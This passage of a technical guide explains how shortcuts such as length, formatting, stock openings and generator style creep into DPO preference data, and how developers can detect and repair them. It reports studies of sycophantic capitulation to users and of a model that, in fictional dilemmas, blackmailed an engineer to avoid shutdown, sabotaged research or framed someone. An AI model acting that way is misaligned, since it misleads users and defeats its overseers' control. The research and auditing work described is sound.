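An accuracy of 80% understates how strongly DPO can teach the feature, because it includes guesses on pairs where the feature doesn't distinguish the answers. When only one answer in the example has the feature, that answer is the chosen one in 21 cases out of 22. If the answers differ in nothing else, the loss is lowest when training raises the log-probability of the answer with the feature, relative to the other answer's, by (ln 21)/β, or about 30 nats at β = 0.1.

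Suppose the intended preference is for accurate figures, and the chosen answer is more accurate in 80% of pairs and less accurate in the rest. Accuracy then supports a gain of only ln 4/β, or about 14 nats. If the feature and accuracy vary independently within each pair, the loss is lowest when the model learns both in full, and their gains add. An inaccurate answer with the feature would then gain over 16 nats more than an accurate answer without it.

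A feature can also look harmless in the dataset as a whole but distinguish the two models' answers within each subject. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the opposite. If the dataset has as many mathematics prompts as coding prompts, p and q are both 50%, and the formula gives chance accuracy. Within each subject, however, the accuracy is 80%, and the model being trained can learn a separate rule for each subject because it always has the prompt.

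### Why more pairs and more steps do not help

The shares p and q depend on the two generators and the prompts, not on how many pairs the developer collects. In the example above, the shortcut's measured accuracy varies by chance by about 0.9 points with 2,000 pairs and 0.09 points with 200,000. Collecting more pairs therefore makes the estimate of its accuracy more precise but doesn't weaken the shortcut, as it would an accidental pattern in a small dataset.

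*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. All pairs count equally at the start of training, so the first gradient step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, this difference is p − q. The model can therefore start learning a shortcut at the first step. A feature with no average difference can also gain weight if it tends to vary with quality.

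The same analysis divides the model's error in deployment into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and disappears as the number of pairs grows. The other arises when the shortcut no longer correlates with quality, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change it. In an experiment with fictional hotels, price, distance and rating determined the right choice, while details such as building age only correlated with it in the training data. Standard DPO reached 92% accuracy on test pairs similar to the training pairs, 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it.

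In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in real safety data. They inserted copies of an emoji into both answers of each pair, usually more in the safe answer, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs. In the test pairs, the safe answer usually had fewer emojis. Even after training with 500 randomly selected extra pairs meant to counter the shortcut, the model ranked only 59.3% of the test pairs correctly.

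More epochs and higher learning rates strengthen a shortcut because the gain on it keeps growing until it reaches its optimum. In the example, the optimum is 30 nats, far more than a short run at a low rate will reach. If p is 100% and q is zero, there is no finite optimum. Adam probably makes this worse because it takes relatively larger steps where gradients are consistent. A formatting habit pushes the weights in the same direction in nearly every batch, while the gradients from the facts of each answer vary more from prompt to prompt.

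A strong shortcut can also leave little training signal for anything else. Suppose every rejected answer opens with the same phrase. With β at 0.1, once training has lowered the log-probability of that phrase by 40 nats, the rest of the answer has almost no further influence on training, even if the model has learned nothing about accuracy.

In Curci and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often did substantial damage when a single pair of models had written the answers, and 10⁻⁷ was frequently the best setting. They extended the search down to 10⁻⁸ for these datasets to make the comparison fair. They did not vary the number of epochs, so the argument against training for more epochs is based on the mechanism rather than a direct experiment.

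### Results with fixed pairs of generators

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Many models had written the answers in this data, and an AI judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced all the answers with ones from two models in the same family, always treating the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this for five pairs of models, training for 1,000 steps each time. The OLMo model averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before DPO.

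| Source of the answers | Change in average score (points) | Pairs with a longer chosen answer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, with a judge | +4.80 | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% | −8 |

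Training on the five single-pair datasets lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the original data, but three got worse when trained on answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

Length can't explain all of this. The chosen answers in the OLMo pairs were not systematically longer, yet these pairs did no better than the others. The loss was also length-normalised.

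To look for other marks, Curci and colleagues took two of the model pairs and described their answers to grade-school mathematics questions by eleven formatting features, such as boxed results, bold text and numbered lists. They trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers using only these features. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100%, meaning perfect separation, for the other.

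Reward accuracy during training was also about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original mix, although the benchmark gains were smaller. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models exploited shortcuts. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because single-pair data could be easier to rank without any shortcut if the judge's labels are noisier or the new answers differ more in quality.

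Finally, they tested whether more generators would help even without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew the two answers of each pair from different tiers and treated the higher tier's answer as the chosen one. The table gives the change in average score in points.

| Model in training | Average of single pairs | Nine generators | Original mix, with a judge |
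|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the three models that benefited, this closed between 16% and 39% of the gap to the judged data. Much of the gain was in instruction-following.

The formula may explain why the gain was only partial. Top-tier models still wrote only chosen answers and bottom-tier models only rejected ones, while middle-tier models wrote both equally often. For any feature, p − q is therefore about two thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. A habit that strong models share, such as writing more, is still a useful predictor, but quirks of individual models matter much less. A quirk found in every answer from one top-tier model and in no other model's answers would predict the label perfectly with a fixed pair of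 models, but with only 56% to 64% accuracy here.

### What these experiments leave open

Curci and colleagues did not remove the marks from a dataset and retrain on it, so they have no direct evidence that the marks caused the poor results. They consider this test impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. The experiment with nine generators is only an indirect test, since it also changed the quality of the answers. Its tiers were based partly on instruction-following scores, which may have helped on the benchmark that improved most.

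The low learning rates also make the average change of −0.14 points hard to interpret. Over 1,000 steps, a peak rate of 10⁻⁸ gives a learning-rate budget of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, less than that of the 31-step run on 2,000 pairs. If higher rates damaged the model, choosing the best-scoring rate would favour one that barely changed it. The average may therefore reflect how little the model could safely learn from the pairs more than how much harm they can do.

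The gap of more than four points might instead come from better chosen answers in the original mix, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. But when Qwen3 32B replaced Qwen3 4B as the source of chosen answers, the OLMo model's gain rose only from 0.46 to 0.67 points, so better chosen answers alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

Fixed pairs have also worked well in experiments by Geng and colleagues, the Olmo 3 team, and Lee and colleagues, so assigning each label to one model is risky but does not always fail. The risk should depend on how large the useful difference is compared with the accidental ones, and on how hard the developer trains the model.

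### Safety training and the model's own answers

In an earlier study, *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to recommend against using many generators. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts for three epochs, varying only the source of the answers. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of answers that received a 5, so lower is better.

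| Chosen and rejected answers | Attack success rate, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best over worst from six models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 22% | 4–39% |
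| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the answers in the "best over worst" rows. Using only the model's own answers was safest for all six models, though for three of them the advantage over the eleven-model pool was only 2 or 3 points, well within the noise of a 100-prompt test.

In a parallel experiment with general prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the same methods made almost no difference to knowledge and common-sense benchmarks. They did not test instruction-following, where Curci and colleagues found their largest differences, so the two results don't conflict.

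When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two groups nearly perfectly. When both came from the model, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped.

Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. The most separable pairs produced unsafe models, and pairs that were very hard to separate also did worse, perhaps because their labels were weak or inconsistent. Moderate separability is not a useful target in itself, because a clear refusal and a harmful answer should be easy to tell apart, and a classifier's score doesn't show whether it relies on the refusal or on the style.

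Wang and colleagues tried to identify the responsible mark, using human-chosen answers paired with the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes solved the problem, but they tested each one separately, so a model might still have relied on the marks they hadn't removed.

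The labels may also have been wrong. In the three worst conditions, the model's own answer was always labelled as rejected, and nobody checked that it was less safe than the chosen answer. All six models had already gone through SFT on safety data, so some of their rejected answers may have been proper refusals. If so, labelling errors rather than a shortcut would have led DPO to train the models away from refusing.

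### Whether the two studies agree

The two studies are compatible if the main danger comes from always giving a generator's answers the same label. Wang and colleagues' results mostly support this reading. Attack success averaged about 55% when the model's own answers were always rejected, but between 22% and 28% when a reward model could mark any generator's answer as chosen or rejected. The pool of eleven models also did slightly better than the pool of six, so using more models was not the problem.

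When one model writes both answers, every feature is equally common in both before the grader picks one. The formula then gives an accuracy of 50%, and any difference between the chosen and rejected answers comes from how the grader chooses. That may be why the model's own (on-policy) answers gave the best results, although they have other advantages too.

Moving from fixed labels to a graded pool also meant that a reward model compared the answers, so the improvement could come from better labels, weaker marks or both. Curci and colleagues' comparison with judged data has the same weakness. A cleaner experiment would keep the generators fixed and train only on pairs that a judge had confirmed.

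Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found the same problem outside safety training. They trained a model on new documents, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them, with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. An AI judge rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct.

The facts therefore differed in only about a third of the pairs, while the style differed in all of them. DPO trained the model away from correct facts as well as from its own style, and accuracy did not improve. On-policy rejected answers offer little protection when the chosen answers come from another source and nobody has checked that the rejected ones are wrong.

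### A habit that no pair displays

A generator can pass on even a habit that doesn't appear in the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer, then challenged its answers in eleven ways. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

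Most of the increase came from the pairs that Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B wrote. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. In 15 runs with different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

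The pairs themselves look harmless. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn, and chosen answers agree with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4% of the time). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made no difference.

The rate of the habit rose with the number of pairs, as the theory predicts for a difference present throughout the dataset. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the full run. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two generators.

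The formula doesn't reveal the problem here, because the feature it would count is almost absent from both answers. One possible explanation is that DPO amplifies the ratio between the two generators' probabilities, and what the model learns on ordinary prompts carries over to situations the pairs don't cover. But larger models tend to give in more often, so the ratio may partly reflect differences in ability. Blank and colleagues also measured the habit in only one kind of conversation.

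### Marks left by each method

When a strong model writes the chosen answers and a weak one the rejected answers, length and formatting are the most obvious marks. Stock openings could be worse because they come first. If the weak model often starts with "Certainly!" and the strong one does not, a change to one or two tokens can produce a large margin, as in the repeated phrase example. Curci and colleagues' eleven features do not include openings, so their classifier would not have detected such a mark.

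Even rare mentions of a model's name can matter. Suppose 2% of chosen answers mention the generator's name or developer and no rejected answer does. The formula gives an accuracy of only 51%, but in the 2% of pairs where a name appears, the name predicts the label perfectly, so the loss sets no finite limit on how far training can raise the name's probability. In a dataset of 2,000 pairs, these 40 examples might be enough to make the model introduce itself by another model's name.

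Pairs that combine the model's own answers with outside ones can contain different marks. Wang and colleagues found leftover template text in their models' own answers, including speaker labels and markers for empty inputs and outputs. A well-edited chosen answer contains none of this, so a model can learn to avoid the template text instead of harmful content. Removing the template text did not make their models safer, so those pairs also contained other marks.

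Refusal phrases are a common mark in safety data. If most chosen answers apologise and decline, the model can learn the apology without learning when to use it, and then refuse harmless requests too. These phrases can also be a poor sign of safety. Wang and colleagues also measured attack success with a common keyword test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. For one Mistral model trained on human-labelled pairs, this test gave a success rate of 90%, while GPT-4o rated only 4% of the answers fully harmful. Most of the answers were apparently acceptable but contained none of the expected phrases.

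When a model is prompted to write a deliberately bad answer, the answer can show traces of that instruction. A model told to be careless may exaggerate its mistakes or say that it is guessing. If real errors look fluent and confident, learning to avoid exaggerated or announced ones won't reduce them.

Small edits avoid most differences in length and formatting. If a developer creates the rejected answer by changing one number, the text before that number is identical in both answers and cancels out of the margin. The model learns only from the number and the text after it, so any regularity in the edits is more dangerous. If the edits always replace a figure such as 4.7 with a round one such as 5, the model can learn to prefer decimals and start inventing precise figures. If the changed number contradicts a total later in the answer, the model can learn to detect contradictions and still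 accept figures that are consistent but wrong.

### When the judge supplies the shortcut

If an AI judge labels the pairs, the same generator can produce both chosen and rejected answers, but the judge can introduce its own bias. Curci and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an answer's length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing influence AI judges. Using more generators doesn't remove such a bias, because the judge applies it to all of their answers.

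The bias may still be much weaker than the one in a fixed pair. The chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the judged OLMo 2 data, compared with 82% for the fixed pair of Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. If length were the only difference between the answers, ordinary DPO with β at 0.1 would reach its lowest loss when the longer answer had gained about 2 nats relative to the shorter one in the judged data, and 15 nats in the Qwen3 data. Some of the preference for longer answers may also be justified, since a fuller answer can be more useful.

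A judge can also pass on less visible habits. Blank and colleagues found that the judged half of the Olmo 3 data made the model give in to users more often, though less than the Qwen3 pairs did. They suggest that a judge selects more answers from capable models, which also tend to be more sycophantic. Correcting the judge's bias toward length or formatting would not remove this effect.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the same problem inside a model. They used a preference objective to train a small adapter that strengthens or weakens internal features people can interpret. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting compared with those for concepts such as honesty. This is indirect evidence about DPO, because the adapter changes the model differently from DPO.

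Evaluation can hide a judge's bias if the same judge, or one with similar biases, also scores the trained model. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A model that has learned only to write more would then win 55% of comparisons with its starting version, and the developer would record an improvement. For a goal such as accurate figures, checking the figures against a trusted source avoids this problem because extra length doesn't raise the score.

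## Checking for shortcuts and repairing the pairs

Most shortcuts are visible in the text of the pairs, so a developer can look for them before training. A habit that no pair displays, such as the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied, shows up only in tests of the trained model, so a full audit needs both checks.

### Predicting the label without judging quality

Before training, the developer tries to predict which answer was chosen while ignoring the intended quality. The simplest predictor always picks the longer answer, and its accuracy is more informative than the average difference in length. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of answers graded from cold to warm. Answers at one end of the scale averaged only 7.7 words more than those at the other, but they were longer in 79.5% of cases.

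The next check is a logistic regression on formatting features. Curci and colleagues used eleven features suited to mathematics, including boxed results, four hash signs before the answer and the number of LaTeX symbols. A chat dataset needs others, such as opening phrases, headings, apologies and model names. Answers that stop mid-sentence can also reveal which generator wrote them, so Curci and colleagues discarded every answer that hit the length limit.

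No developer will think of every feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns from unlabelled examples and write each one as a short program that returns true or false. It tests the patterns on one part of the data and keeps those whose link to the label recurs in another part. The second test matters because about ten of every 200 patterns unrelated to the label would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

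The last predictor is a text classifier that receives one answer at a time, without its prompt. Even a crude version can do well. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo and colleagues (2026) separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with an AUROC of 0.71. They used six features covering negation, hedging and length, without the questions.

The developer should again split the data by prompt and report accuracy for each subject, since opposite patterns in mathematics and coding can cancel out in the total. With 200 pairs in a subject, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a result of 55% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

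### Reading the scores

A high score is a bad sign only if the predictor could not have detected the intended quality. A classifier that doesn't see the prompt can rarely tell whether a figure is accurate, so 75% accuracy on pairs meant to teach accurate figures would point to a shortcut. Warmth is a property of the wording, so the classifier should be able to detect it. In the cold-to-warm dataset, seven surface features correctly sorted 65.6% of answers into three groups, compared with 48.3% for word count alone. The features included counts of pronouns such as "we" and "you", which may be part of what makes an answer warm.

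Curci and colleagues argue that a format the task requires can't be a shortcut, because it would appear in both answers. But a weak model may leave out a required format, and then the difference in style is a real error.

The pairs that a predictor gets wrong help distinguish the two cases. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 82% of 2,000 pairs and shorter or equal in length in the other 360. If raters find the chosen answer more accurate about as often in those 360 pairs as in the rest, length and accuracy vary independently, and the developer can balance length without losing much. If the longer answer is usually more accurate, whether it was chosen or rejected, length is a useful sign of accuracy and many of the 360 labels are wrong.

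In the worst case, style is nearly all a model can learn from the labels. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 1,625 pairs of descriptions of the emotions in video clips. The descriptions in each pair came from two different models, out of seven in total, and people had marked the more accurate one. The table gives weighted F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, and random guessing scores about 50. The last column covers the 552 pairs in which people preferred the description from the model with the lower overall win rate.

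| Predictor | All pairs | Similar length | Lower-ranked model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Names of the generators only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and names | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained 7B model, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained 7B model with video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Text-only reward model | 61.3 | 62.4 | 26.6 |
| The same, trained to ignore length and generator | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

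A regression on length and the generators' names did about as well as the trained models, including one that had the video. The trained models weren't given the names but could infer them from style, since even a simple word-frequency classifier identified which generator wrote a description 99.5% of the time. Restricting the test to pairs of similar length barely changed the trained models' scores, so a dataset that passes the length check can still fail badly on style.

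Human-labelled pairs can look very different when one model writes most of the answers, as in the safety part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that neither length nor semantic similarity alone separates chosen from rejected answers in HH-RLHF, and that refusals are about equally common in both.

### Testing whether the model learned the cue

A correlation in the data does harm only if the model learns it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two text classifiers by having GPT-4o remove a cue from each example while preserving its meaning, then measuring how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, they found no cue that the model relied on, and correcting for the correlated cues did not help.

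A developer can adapt this test to DPO by turning the bulleted lists in held-out answers into prose and recomputing the rewards. If the rewards fall sharply although the content is the same, the model has learned to favour lists. Separately rewording the original answers while keeping their lists shows how much of the fall comes from rewording alone.

Held-out pairs from other generators provide a broader check. The developer takes a few hundred new prompts, collects answers from two models that weren't used to make the training data, and confirms the labels independently. If reward accuracy is 90% on the original held-out pairs and 60% on the new ones, the model probably relies on the original generators' habits. Accuracy may also be lower because the new answers differ less in quality, so raters should score the quality gap between answers in both sets.

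The most direct test uses pairs in which the shortcut and the intended preference point in opposite directions, for example a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one. Let q be the relative gain due to the intended quality and s the gain due to the shortcut. If the two effects add up, then

average gain where the cues agree = q + s

average gain where they conflict = q − s

Suppose the gains are 22 and −6 nats. Then q is 8 and s is 14, so the model has learned the intended preference but gives more weight to the shortcut. More steps on the same pairs would probably increase both q and s.

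Yang and colleagues found this pattern in the conflicting pairs. In 63% to 80% of them, the trained models chose the response from the generator that usually wins, which is why the scores in the last column are far below chance.

Conflicting pairs are often rare in the original data, so the developer may have to write them. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write false answers with the negation, hedging and greater length typical of true ones, and true answers as bare statements. For a second set, they told the language model to write naturally, without trying to include or avoid these features, and did not show it the classifier's word lists. This second set is a useful control because deliberately inverted answers may contain distinctive patterns of their own.

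Finally, the developer should check the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts, recording length and formatting along with the target behaviour. If the share of answers with accurate figures rises from 20% to 35% while the average answer grows from 250 to 400 tokens, part of the gain may come from writing more. Asking the model for answers of at most two sentences, both before and after training, greatly reduces the effect of length and formatting on the comparison.

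### When the test resembles the training data

Good results on familiar prompts can hide failures on unfamiliar ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

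They first trained the model on about 10,000 synthetic transcripts of an assistant declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced better answers by adding instructions about ethics and values to the prompt, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers, which explained the assistant's reasons more fully, cut the rate to about 3%. Expanding this dataset from roughly 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

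However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. In a much less similar dataset, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face, so the model never has to act itself. With only 3 million tokens, this dataset matched the best result on the three tests, and the model trained on it also did better on the audits.

Answer quality also mattered here. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

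These experiments used supervised training, so they don't show how large the effect would be with DPO. The same risk exists whenever a model is trained on synthetic preference data and tested on prompts from the same template. A developer who trains a model to give accurate figures using questions about company reports should also test it on, say, population statistics and sports results.

### Removing faulty or revealing pairs

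The easiest repair is to delete leftover template text, mentions of model names, unfinished answers and pairs with wrong labels. This is worth doing but may not be enough, as Wang and colleagues found with the stray formatting in their safety data.

A developer can also remove the pairs that a surface classifier predicts most easily. Namjoo and colleagues cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476 in this way, and the AUROC of their six-feature classifier fell from 0.71 to 0.53, close to chance. Model rankings on the benchmark stayed much the same. This shows that pruning can remove a cue, but because TruthfulQA is a benchmark rather than training data, it doesn't show that DPO works better after pruning.

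Pruning can remove much of a small dataset. If the chosen answer is longer in 82% of 2,000 pairs, balancing the two directions leaves 360 of each kind, or 720 pairs. The developer also balances only the features that the classifier uses.

### Controlling length

In the Olmo team's unfiltered data for its instruction-following model, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the pairs. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. It did not apply this limit to the other subsets, and noted that longer answers help with reasoning tasks.

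According to *Olmo 3*, the filter made answers substantially shorter but lowered scores on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH. In informal comparisons, the team almost always preferred the more concise model. After reinforcement learning, that model also outperformed the one without length control, and its scores rose more steadily during training. The team suggests that a concise 7-billion-parameter model makes better use of the 8,000-token limit on each answer during reinforcement learning. A developer who stops after DPO may therefore see only the drop in mathematics scores.

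Limiting the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers doesn't remove the length cue. If every chosen answer is between 1 and 100 tokens longer, length still predicts the label perfectly. After filtering, the developer should check again how often the chosen answer is longer. Matching the average lengths isn't enough either, because length can still predict the label within each subject.

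Another option is to change the loss, which keeps all the pairs. Length-normalised DPO is the most common choice, but it doesn't change which answers carry the chosen label. The Olmo team used this loss and still found the filter useful. Curci and colleagues also used it, and their models did poorly on pairs from fixed generators.

A length-regularised loss goes further by adding a penalty of α per token to the objective behind DPO. The reward then becomes β · log(π / π₀) + α · |y|, plus a constant that cancels, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss for a pair is

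loss = −log σ(m + α · (|c| − |r|))

where |c| and |r| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the added term is 2. Such a pair starts training with 24% of its usual weight, while a pair whose chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter starts with 176%. The loss thus gives more weight to pairs that go against the length trend.

The developer can set α to the coefficient of a logistic regression that predicts the label from the length difference alone. For the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, where the chosen answer is longer 82% of the time and the median difference is about 130 tokens, a rough value is ln(0.82/0.18)/130 ≈ 0.012. This value treats the whole preference for longer answers as unwanted, so a smaller α makes sense if some of the extra length is useful. After the repair, the loss no longer starts at 0.693. The repair corrects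 only for length, so formatting, stock phrases and all other cues remain.

### Changing who writes the answers

If one model writes both answers in a pair, they can't be told apart by which model wrote them. In Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, this approach gave the lowest attack success rate, and the result was the same with a second set of harmful prompts from HH-RLHF. The labels still reflect the grader's preferences, such as a preference for longer answers.

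If the answers have to come from several models, each model should write both chosen and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of sources. If models A and B wrote the answers, A's answer should be the chosen one in half the pairs and B's in the other half, so that knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help predict its label.

The size of a balanced set depends on how often the weaker model gives the better answer. In the best dataset from Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels based on model size. If the smaller model gave the better answer wherever GPT-4o disagreed, 2,000 pairs would include about 390 wins for the smaller model. Matching those with 390 wins for the larger model would leave about 780 pairs. Some of the smaller model's 390 wins will be errors by the judge, so they deserve a second check.

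Curci and colleagues have some indirect evidence for having the same generator write both chosen and rejected answers. They built one dataset from nine generators, in which middle-tier models wrote both kinds of answer, and another from seven generators that each wrote only one kind. Averaged over four trained models, the gains were 0.42 points with single pairs of generators, 0.65 with the seven and 1.01 with the nine. The two larger pools also contained different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having generators write both kinds of answer.

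### Editing only the intended property

Minimal edits, such as changing one number in a correct answer, remove most accidental differences between the two answers in a pair, and a program can confirm that nothing else changed. Edits to less exact properties, such as tone, can follow Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure. One language model makes the edit, another checks that the meaning is preserved, and failed attempts are sent back with feedback.

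Edits can leave traces, and if the developer edits only rejected answers, those traces predict the label. To fix this, the developer can create the rejected answer in half the pairs by corrupting a correct answer, and create the chosen answer in the other half by correcting the model's own wrong answer. Edited texts are then equally common among chosen and rejected answers.

The pink elephant experiment by Castricato and colleagues shows that DPO can learn from revised answers, but the revisions were not minimal and could also have differed from the original answers in style.

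With DPO, minimal edits make it easier for both the chosen and rejected answers to lose probability, because similar answers tend to have similar gradients. The developer should therefore watch the chosen reward closely. Edited pairs also teach the model to avoid only the faults that someone thought to introduce. A model that gets figures wrong because it misreads tables may learn little from random changes to numbers.

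### Adding counter-examples

Counter-examples are pairs in which only the rejected answer has the shortcut feature. Adding them weakens a shortcut without discarding existing pairs, but it takes many. In the earlier example of a feature with an optimal gain of about 30 nats, 2,000 pairs would include 1,260 in which only the chosen answer has the feature and 60 counter-examples. Adding 200 more counter-examples lowers the optimal gain to 16 nats, adding 600 lowers it to 6.5, and adding 1,200 removes it. The need for so many may help explain why 500 random extra pairs did so little against the emoji shortcut in the experiment by Moya and colleagues.

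Counter-examples of only one kind can create a new shortcut. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained two models not to follow misleading hints. For questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but wrongly with a misleading one, they paired a correct answer with the wrong one. One version of the training data included only prompts with the misleading hint. A balanced version used the same two answers with four prompts in equal shares: no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. Both versions used standard DPO with the same training budget. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

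| Model and training | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before DPO | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% |
| Misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Balanced | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before DPO | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| Balanced | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

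Training on misleading hints alone made the Llama model much worse at using correct ones, a 22-point drop that a test with only misleading hints would not have shown. The balanced version resisted misleading hints about equally well without this loss. Matching the pairs also mattered for the Qwen model, whose accuracy with misleading hints was 72.7% when Sun and colleagues trained it on random, unmatched pairs. They trained each version with a single random seed, but the Llama model's drop is too large to be noise from the choice of test questions.

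The repair was fairly specific and barely changed how often the models went along with a user's stated belief. On a separate set of 300 questions testing this, the balanced Qwen model went along with the user 18.0% of the time, the same as before, and Llama's rate went from 14.3% to 14.0%. A developer who wants to reduce agreement with users would need counter-examples for that too.

### Losing signal along with the style

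Any repair that removes a difference in style can also remove part of the intended preference. In the last two rows of Yang and colleagues' results, training the reward model to ignore length and generator stopped it from favouring the usual winner, but its overall score fell from 61.3 to 50.5, which is no better than guessing. The labels may have contained little else that the model could learn. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the correction may have removed real differences in quality that went along with style.

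To see what a repair removed, the developer can have raters score the intended quality in about 200 pairs before and after the repair. If the chosen answer was more accurate in 80% of pairs before the repair but only 60% afterwards, the repair has removed too much signal. When pruning leaves 720 of 2,000 pairs, the developer should also train on 720 random pairs from the original set to separate the effect of removing the shortcut from the effect of having fewer pairs.

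## Choosing the next run: a worked case

Responses to a failed run range from counting existing results again, which takes minutes, to building thousands of new pairs, which can take weeks. The following case and all its results are fictional. It presents these responses in order of how long they take.

A developer wants an 8-billion-parameter chat model to stop agreeing with users' factual errors, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The dataset has 2,000 pairs. A strong model wrote the chosen answers, which correct the user, and a model told to flatter the user wrote the rejected ones. The developer trains all the weights with ordinary DPO for one epoch (31 steps at a batch size of 64), with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β at 0.1. The model agreed with the error on 80 of 200 test prompts before training (40%) and on 78 afterwards (39%).

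### Enlarging the test

If each model had answered its own random set of 200 prompts, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. The 95% interval would extend from an 11-point fall to a 9-point rise, so the run might have been a moderate success.

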